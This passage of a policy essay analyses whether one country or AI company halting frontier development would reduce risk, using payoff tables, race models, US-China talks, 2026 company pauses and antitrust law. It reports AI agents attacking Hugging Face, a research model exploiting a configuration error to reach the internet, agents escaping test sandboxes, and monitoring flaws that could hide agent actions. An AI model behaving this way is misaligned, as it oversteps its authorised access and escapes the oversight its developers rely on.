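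Amodei also wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Under his rule, a lead of about seven months is too short for that, so the US would have to enlarge its lead or persuade China to slow down as well. IFP thinks policy could at best extend the lead to more than two years, through much tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and action against distillation.

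A larger lead would help only if the US were willing to use some of it to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She inferred from the policies meant to slow China down that the implicit answer was the larger, the better. Officials who want to keep every month of the lead will not give any of it up for safety, however large it becomes.

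The most deliberate way to use a lead is a surgical pause, a stop slightly shorter than the lead itself. The forward-looking gap sets the pause's maximum length, because the leader has to resume before its rivals reach the point where it stopped. The estimates above would allow about nine months, or rather more if the best models were unreleased and nobody had stolen them.

However, a pause may delay the threshold by less than its own length, because better chips will have become available in the meantime and a company may progress faster when it resumes. Suppose it pauses for six months and then moves 1.5 times as fast as before until it has made up the lost ground. If the threshold was 12 months away when the pause began, the company reaches it after 14 months, a delay of two months. If the threshold was three months away, the delay is five months, and if it was 18 months away or more,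 there is no delay.

The speed of 1.5 is invented, but any catch-up favours pausing close to the threshold, when there is less distance left in which to make up time. A company that misjudges where the threshold is may pause too early and lose most of the delay to catch-up, or pause too late, after passing the point where it meant to stop. The safety research done during the pause is still useful even if the delay disappears.

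A country that paused would have a good reason to catch up quickly afterwards, which is to regain ground on rivals that had carried on. Its government could preserve the delay by limiting how fast companies scaled up their training runs after the pause, but it would have to accept a smaller lead.

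## Would rivals stop, continue or speed up?

Chinese developers could probably keep working after an American halt, though perhaps more slowly than today's leaders. Premise 2 is that they would want to. In a race between countries, whether they would depends largely on what the governments expect to gain by winning and how much they fear losing control of the AI they build.

### Two versions of the race

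People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by continuing, no matter what the other does. It could instead be a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too.

Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to race or hold back. The payoffs here are invented. A country gets 100 if it wins and keeps control of its AI, 20 if its rival wins and keeps control of its AI, and 0 if either country's AI causes a loss of control (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot correct). If both hold back, each gets 70. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The chance of losing control is p whether one country races or both do.

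If p is 10%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

| p = 10% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 70, 70 | 18, 90 |
| A races | 90, 18 | 54, 54 |

Developer B gets a higher payoff by racing, whether developer A holds back (90 against 70) or races (54 against 18), and the same is true for A. Both therefore race and get 54, although each would get 70 if both held back. If A halts alone, B keeps racing.

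If p is 50%, the same payoffs produce a stag hunt.

| p = 50% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 70, 70 | 10, 50 |
| A races | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

B still races if A does (30 for racing against 10 for holding back), but now prefers to hold back if A holds back (70 against 50 for racing). A's halt gives B a reason to stop, provided B believes A has really halted.

The tables differ only in p, the chance of losing control. The game changes when p reaches 30%, because winning alone, worth 100 × (1 − p), is then worth no more than joint restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In this example, they would accept any risk below 30%, even with a rival willing to stop.

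Each government's choice depends on its own estimate of the risk and on what it expects the other to do. If government A puts the risk at 10% and government B puts it at 50%, A will race whatever B does, and B, expecting that, will race too. Even two worried governments may fail to stop. A government that puts the risk at 50% is better off holding back only if the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. The threshold is 71% at a risk of 40% and 14% at a risk of 80%.

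Racing is probably more dangerous when two countries do it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argue that racing leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability. Suppose the chance of losing control is 50% with one country racing and 90% with two. A country whose rival is racing then gets a payoff of 6 by joining in and 10 by staying out. Holding back is better whatever the rival does, so a government that believed these numbers would halt even if nobody followed.

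The tables have no option to speed up, but the payoffs suggest when a rival might. A country that races mainly to win has more reason to spend heavily once the favourite has dropped out, because its chance of winning is much higher, while a country that races mainly because it fears a rival's victory has less to fear and can slow down. An American halt could therefore lead China to speed up or slow down, depending on which motive is stronger.

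### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, which is about how careful the competitors would be. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

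A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The "enmity" e runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ determines how much skill matters. If μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by taking fewer safety precautions.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

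s = μ / (e × n)

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both mean fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies the three formulas with μ = 1.

| Chance of disaster | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
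|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know no capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Teams know only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Teams know everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race in the model more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of precaution equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions. Extra teams nearly always add to the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, having more teams makes the winner less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

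The model offers some support for a unilateral halt. If one of two rivals stops, the other gains nothing by skimping on safety, so it takes full precautions and the risk falls to zero. If one of five stops, with enmity 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the risk falls only from 80% to 75%. The first result assumes that any team can achieve total safety by accepting a lower score, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee safety for a system far more capable than people. The model also gives teams no option to stop, so it can't be used to predict whether a rival would continue, only how carefully it would do so.

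*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold and both face the same hazard of disaster. In this model, perpetual racing is sustained when risk is low but ruled out when it is high. That resembles the change from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, although the firms here make their choices over time.

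Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, which revises the earlier conclusion that ignorance is safer. This is probably because restraint lasts only if each side can notice and respond when the other speeds up. Their result matters more for a halt, since the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model could not agree to slow down. Secrecy might make a team more cautious in a race it can't leave, but it also makes it harder to persuade a rival to stop.

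### What Beijing wants

American debate often assumes that China will never slow down. The host of The Cognitive Revolution noted this assumption in many policy discussions during *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. He had heard it even from technical staff at the leading AI companies.

China's government has a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Huey-Meei Chang, a specialist on Chinese technology at Georgetown University, told The Diplomat that success was "plausible, even probable". But leading in AI could mean having the most useful applications, the largest industry or the most capable models, and only the last necessarily involves racing towards an intelligence explosion.

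Two analysts of Chinese AI on the podcast Your Undivided Attention doubted that China is aiming for superintelligence. Selena Xu argued that Chinese companies want to make a profit rather than build artificial general intelligence. Matt Sheehan argued that the Chinese government, which has few advanced chips, would be unlikely to tell local officials everywhere to deploy AI if it wanted to concentrate those chips in one crash programme. He also thought it was a misconception that Xi Jinping personally dictates AI policy.

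This is good evidence against a secret national project, but weaker evidence that China would stop. ByteDance's ban on copying rivals' models suggests that at least one large company wants to lead. A company that only wants to sell coding agents could also cause an intelligence explosion without aiming for one, if those agents become good enough at AI research.

In September, Chinese commentators were suspicious of the American calls for a slowdown. In the state-run Global Times, Qi quoted several experts who saw the calls as a way to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the proposals a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them a decisive advantage. Zhou Mi, at a research academy under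 China's commerce ministry, said the US always assumes other countries will treat it as it would treat them.

A state newspaper chooses which experts to quote, so these views can't be taken as what Chinese researchers think privately. A proposal from Washington would still have to overcome the suspicion the experts expressed, which had some basis because Amodei's essay called for tighter chip controls on China as well as slower development.

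China's official response was less hostile but equally noncommittal. Qi reported that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called for open and inclusive AI development and criticised fear-mongering and "vicious competition". Guo did not offer to slow down if the US did. On 13 November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked for more dialogue and cooperation on AI and objected to treating too many matters as security issues, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026).

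Xi has said somewhat more about the danger itself. According to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, he told Trump on 19 November that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). If Beijing takes loss of control seriously, its incentives may be closer to those of the stag hunt than Americans assume. But it could say this and still build superintelligence as fast as possible if it expected its controls to work.

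### What Washington wants

American leaders have been clearer that they want to win. In September, Trump explained his opposition to slowing down by saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted by Kumari). Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium and said AI companies can regulate themselves, according to Qi. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that the US had to stay ahead of China.

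Bessent had taken the same position months earlier, in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) in June. He described China as second and "trailing substantially", and said the US wanted to keep its lead. In the same episode, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country could not lose "the AI arms race". We would expect such statements from players who think they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The statements would also give Chinese leaders who were in a stag hunt a good reason to keep racing.

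Some people in Washington hope that a larger American lead would make officials comfortable with a slower pace. Qian doubts it, because the worry about China doesn't depend only on how far ahead American models are. When benchmarks show a comfortable lead, people point to some other Chinese advantage that might soon cancel it. She calls these arguments the "but China" bundle.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but its industry consumes almost two thirds of it, and surplus power cannot replace missing chips. Some people fear China's access to data. Qian replies that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, that China's large platforms block outside crawlers, and that laboratories in both countries therefore train mostly on the same, largely Western, internet. Others point to researchers who return to China, though most of those who move to American institutions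 stay there.

The bundle also includes China's strengths in selling AI products, spreading them through the economy and getting foreigners to use its open-weight models. Qian thinks none of these would let China take the lead at the frontier during a slowdown, but each gives officials another reason to wait. She concludes that unless people confront the anxiety itself, "get ahead first" will always be an argument against regulating the speed of development.

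Bessent's remarks fit her account well, since he called the American lead substantial and treated this as a reason to protect it. But a lead may also make officials more willing to talk. Kyle Chan said that Trump's confidence that the US is ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions with China, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. So far the lead has produced talks, but not the slowdown that Qian's argument is about.

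### What the talks have produced

Trump and Xi first agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Beijing in May (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Bessent said at the time that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep the most capable models away from non-state actors. In September he proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York, and their discussion did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue during this round of trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

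The proposal became an agreement during Xi's state visit later that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both this text and the White House version, which is nearly identical but uses "super intelligence". Trump prefers that name for AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about AI far beyond human ability.

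The planned US-China AI incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. If an American AI agent broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on.

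Bessent hoped the November round would also cover how to test advanced models before release. Officials set that round for the 27th, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Before then, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

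The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

Trump's statements about regulation changed more. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", saying that super intelligence "may be too super". He gave no details, and in the same briefing he promised to keep pushing for new American data centres, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted AI rules for safety, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*.

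Nothing that either government has announced would slow development. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the two governments could achieve, partly because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Still, he thought the dialogue could help each government understand the risks. That may matter more than the hotline if the governments' incentives to race depend on how dangerous they think AI is.

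### Would a halt be a signal or a concession?

Supporters of moving first argue that a halt would show sincerity. A government can talk about slowing down without giving anything up, which is roughly Ma's complaint, but one that stopped its own companies would lose revenue and part of its lead. A government that was only trying to trick its rival into stopping would be unlikely to accept those losses. Opponents argue that China would have less reason to sign an agreement if it already had the halt it might otherwise have made concessions to get.

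The earlier example gives a rough idea of how persuasive the signal would have to be. Suppose p is 50%, and negotiating while both sides race has a 10% chance of producing a joint halt. Negotiating is then worth 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 30, or 34. Halting first is worth 70 if the rival follows and 10 if it doesn't, so it is the better choice only if the rival is more than 40% likely to follow. That threshold falls to about 21% if p is 80% and rises to about 72% if p is 10%. A government that thinks the danger is small should therefore halt first only if the signal would be very persuasive, and a rival who shared its view would have little reason to follow anyway.

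These figures assume that the country can't reverse its halt. If it could resume after a few months and still get 28, say, instead of 10, the break-even figure at p = 50% would fall from 40% to 14%. This makes a temporary halt with a public deadline look much more attractive than an indefinite one. But a halt that can be reversed with little loss is also a weaker signal, because a government that meant to win might be willing to call one too.

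A country that halted would keep some bargaining power, since it could threaten to resume. The US would also still control exports of advanced chips, which China needs to go beyond the frontier. So far the US has kept those controls out of the AI talks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP in May that separate meetings on chips might improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24. But separating the two issues also prevents Washington from offering chips in exchange for restraint.

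Chip controls make a halt safer for the US by slowing China down, but they also make the halt look more like containment. If Washington tightened the controls while halting, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that it was only protecting its lead. If it relaxed them to prove its good faith, it would help China continue. Washington could avoid part of this problem by offering to relax the controls only after China had also stopped, though each side would still need a way to check the other's compliance.

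Kumari reports that Amodei thinks an agreement needs either strong verification or terms narrow enough that cheating would not bring an overwhelming military advantage. He suggests limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement as one possible agreement. He considers a broad slowdown much harder to achieve because the incentive to defect could be enormous.

No country has yet halted frontier AI, so nobody knows how likely China would be to follow. The statements above suggest that it would carry on at first. Evidence shared with the halt may be the best chance of changing that. If American companies stopped because their own tests showed they were losing control of their systems, and they shared the results, Chinese leaders would learn something about the danger as well as about American intentions. A halt that was unexplained or looked like a response to domestic politics would give them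 much less reason to revise their estimate of the risk.

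## What happens when one company stops alone

The claim that a halt only relocates an intelligence explosion is strongest when one company stops alone. That company has rivals nearby that already train frontier models and could hire its staff, whereas Chinese developers would need more chips and time to replace the whole American industry if it stopped. By 2026, one of the leading companies had included the claim in its own safety policy.

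### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must add as its models reach specified levels of capability and risk. In earlier versions, Anthropic also pledged to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published plans for safety work, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports about Anthropic's models.

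The old rule applied to Anthropic regardless of what its rivals did. The new one provides for a pause only when Anthropic is far enough ahead to keep its lead, which applies the reasoning behind a surgical pause to a single company. Anthropic may seldom have such a lead. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei says leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

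According to Semafor's headline, the change was meant to avoid slower development. In June, Anthropic argued more fully that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to its rivals (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). Anthropic would support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said the same week that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", and that democratic governments should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

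Either position lets a company carry on until someone else acts. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's call was genuine and that he expected Amodei to keep going at full speed.

### The pauses of 2026

Later that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI acted first, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It paused reinforcement learning, slowed other development and suspended some work on its next model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) details the training pause, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

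| Pause | What stopped | What continued | What rivals released or announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Work on GPT-6 Astra that met stricter controls | Grok 4.6, an experimental DeepSeek model |
| Anthropic, several weeks, announced 31 August | Higher-risk training environments and external hacking tests | Preparation of Claude Fable 5.1, released 1 September | Grok 4.6, an experimental DeepSeek model |
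| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Sales of released models | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
| OpenAI, October | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November | Further Gemini 4 models |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of its next model | Small-scale research, sales and some releases | GPT-6.2 Astra, further Gemini 4 models |

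The September pause was the broadest. OpenAI stopped nearly all work with its most capable models while it strengthened its defences, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

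OpenAI decided for itself when to end its pause. It fixed the flaws, barred frontier training from the internet and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, but disclosed this only on 23 October. On 22 October, METR and the safety group Redwood Research had reported weaknesses from an earlier pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

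OpenAI showed a different kind of restraint with GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI cancelled the public launch planned for October but had a successor ready the following month.

No rival appears to have stopped because OpenAI did. Anthropic's summer pause overlapped with OpenAI's, but Anthropic was also dealing with incidents involving its own models. Google kept going throughout the autumn. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

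That record fits the claim that rivals carry on, but it is weak evidence about what would happen in a long halt. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause, so it must have finished training the model beforehand. A rival that wanted to exploit the pause could hardly have planned a training run, found the chips and hired the staff in 11 days. Investors and researchers had no reason to leave OpenAI either, since it was still selling its models and evidently meant to resume.

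Rivals also had little reason to stop too, because OpenAI was repairing faults in its own systems and didn't ask others to stop. If a company stopped for two years because it believed nobody could control the next generation of models, its rivals would have more time to take its customers, but they would also have more reason to consider stopping themselves. The 2026 pauses were too short to test either response.

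In a longer case, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. This is the best available evidence that a company loses ground when it holds back alone. However, Anthropic delayed the model's release, not its development. If Amodei meant the lead in released models, the loss doesn't show that rivals had gained on Anthropic's internal work, and it is the internal work that matters for an intelligence explosion.

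### Amodei's two essays

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He had become convinced that AI was advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, which makes it worth slowing down to study them.

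His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators continuing access like that of its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

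Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which lets outsiders see what a company is doing but doesn't slow it down. The steps that would limit speed depended on other companies or governments.

Sam Altman agreed the same day that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, would also admit evaluators. This was the only specific pledge of Anthropic's that OpenAI matched. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported slowing down, but WKAR noted that the executives didn't share a vision of how to do it.

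In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour follows what its developers intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if the improvements are not good enough by January. Small-scale research continues during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), so the company may make up part of the lost time.

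Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Mathur reports that the company also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Moving people from pretraining to safety could slow Anthropic for longer than six weeks if they stay there.

The most novel measure is a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days and lets a regulator extend the wait.

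A required wait between generations of models limits how many can build on one another in a year, however fast each one works. The limit is 26 generations with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days, and four with 90 days. For the 49 generations in Chalmers's example of 10% gains, the waiting alone would take almost two years with a 14-day wait and 12 years with a 90-day wait. Larger gains per generation would shorten both periods. Although a company that adopts the rule alone slows only its own models, the wait acts directly on the feedback that drives an intelligence explosion.

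The wait of 60 to 90 days is one of five principles Amodei proposed for legislation. The others, as Mynavi News summarises them, are:

- compulsory risk assessments, including before a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally
- tests and audits by a government agency or a licensed third party, with power to block unacceptable models
- independent evaluators inside each company
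- safety standards that rise with a model's capability, with power to stop training or release if a model falls short

Part 2 therefore turns to law for some of what the first essay left to agreement between companies. It also contains Amodei's unilateral promise that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop".

### Too weak, or too good for the leaders

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would find out if it couldn't. Without a stated test, nobody can tell when Amodei's promise to stop would apply. Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed legislation but doubts that risk reports and audits would restrain a company determined to satisfy only the letter of the law. He also thinks Amodei overstates the worry about China, and wants him to say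 whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't confirm the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are ready. Anthropic had listed the delay as a risk to investors in its stock market prospectus on 26 October, before presenting it in November as an example to others. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though it has since held back the general release of some newer models until it can detect misuse better.

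Even taken at face value, six weeks is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Freedom Bunker quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race this close. Both can be true, and together they show that one company can delay only briefly if it intends to stay ahead.

Other critics say that slowing down would protect the companies already ahead. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, told WKAR that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few laboratories with the most compute, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, warned that smaller companies might have to sell themselves to a leader or close. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise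 them if they hindered it. Anthropic's February change to its scaling policy gives that prediction some support.

The complaint that a slowdown protects incumbents applies to one that binds every company, because that could lock in their current ranking. A company that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to catch up, so smaller developers should welcome a unilateral halt by Anthropic. That chance to catch up is also why people worried about an intelligence explosion doubt that the halt would achieve much.

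### What competition law allows

American law makes a similar distinction. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact between competitors to develop AI more slowly could look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that existing protections for joint research only partly cover such a pact. A company may legally decide on its own to slow down, because it has made no agreement.

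On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, in a federal court in northern California. They say the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, mostly through the public exchange of 12 September, and that this reduces the value of paid subscriptions. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They object to the companies substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability", not to companies slowing down individually, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

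The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement, not just similar opinions. The executives' public statements give them limited help, since Altman's specific pledge concerned evaluators and Musk expected research to continue. The companies' steady releases since then don't look like the result of a pact either.

The case is still at an early stage. In October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other defendants and take its dispute to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let it separate, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The ruling is about which companies stand trial together and doesn't decide whether they broke the law.

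Amodei had foreseen the problem and, in his September essay, asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026).

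Competition officials were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. All three are quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

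Kanter's answer works better for some kinds of cooperation than others. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing technical information about cyber threats between companies was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Laboratories could probably exchange warnings about dangerous model behaviour on similar terms. But Mondaq points out that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates, which a joint halt would require. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance.

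The law therefore obstructs a unilateral halt least, although rivals can undo that kind of halt most easily. Companies that want others to stop too can lobby for legislation, since obeying a statute is not a private agreement. A statute would also bind companies that refused to sign such an agreement. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggests that the Democratic majority in the new Congress may improve the chances of an AI law, but Trump could still veto it.

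## Does it matter who builds it first?

Premise 5 is that the developer who takes the lead after a halt would be worse than the one that halted, if it reached an intelligence explosion first. It could be worse because it is more likely to lose control of its AI, or because it would keep control and do more harm with it. People who worry mainly about loss of control often reach the opposite conclusion about a halt from people who worry mainly about what a developer would do with an AI it controls.

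### Loss of control and harmful use

Let m be the probability that the developer that sets off an intelligence explosion loses control of its AI. Let u be the expected loss from harmful use if the AI does obey, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 1 (as bad as losing control). Harmful use includes repression or conquest by a government as well as attacks by criminals. The total expected loss is then

m + (1 − m)u

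The factor (1 − m) appears because people can only misuse a system that obeys them.

As an invented example, suppose the developer that halts has a u of 0.1 and its successor has a u of 0.3. Suppose also that the successor's m is 0.05 lower because the delay gives researchers more time.

| m before the halt | Loss without a halt | Cost of relocation | Gain from delay | Loss with a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
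| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.895 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.035 | 0.615 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.035 | 0.335 |

The halt helps if m starts at 0.9 and does harm if m starts at 0.1. The gain from delay is the same in every row, but the loss from relocation is (1 − m) times the difference in u, so it is largest when m is low and the developer would probably have kept control. The gain and the loss are equal when m is 0.825. If m is high and the same for every developer, relocation does little harm, and the halt's effect comes mainly from the delay.

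Opponents of a unilateral halt are in an odd position when they argue that it would only move an intelligence explosion to other developers. Such a move matters most to people who think loss of control is unlikely, and those people already had the least reason to want a halt.

The example also assumes that the successor is certain to arrive. In the earlier example with three developers, A would have been first in 55 of 100 versions of the decade, and in 19 of those nobody arrived if A halted. If the loss in those 19 cases is zero, the halt lowers the decade's expected loss from 0.55 to 0.40 at an m of 0.5. At an m of 0.1 the halt still does harm, but it raises the loss only from 0.19 to 0.22. The balance point falls from 0.825 to about 0.17. Premise 5 therefore matters much less if the halt has a fair chance of preventing an explosion for the period that matters.

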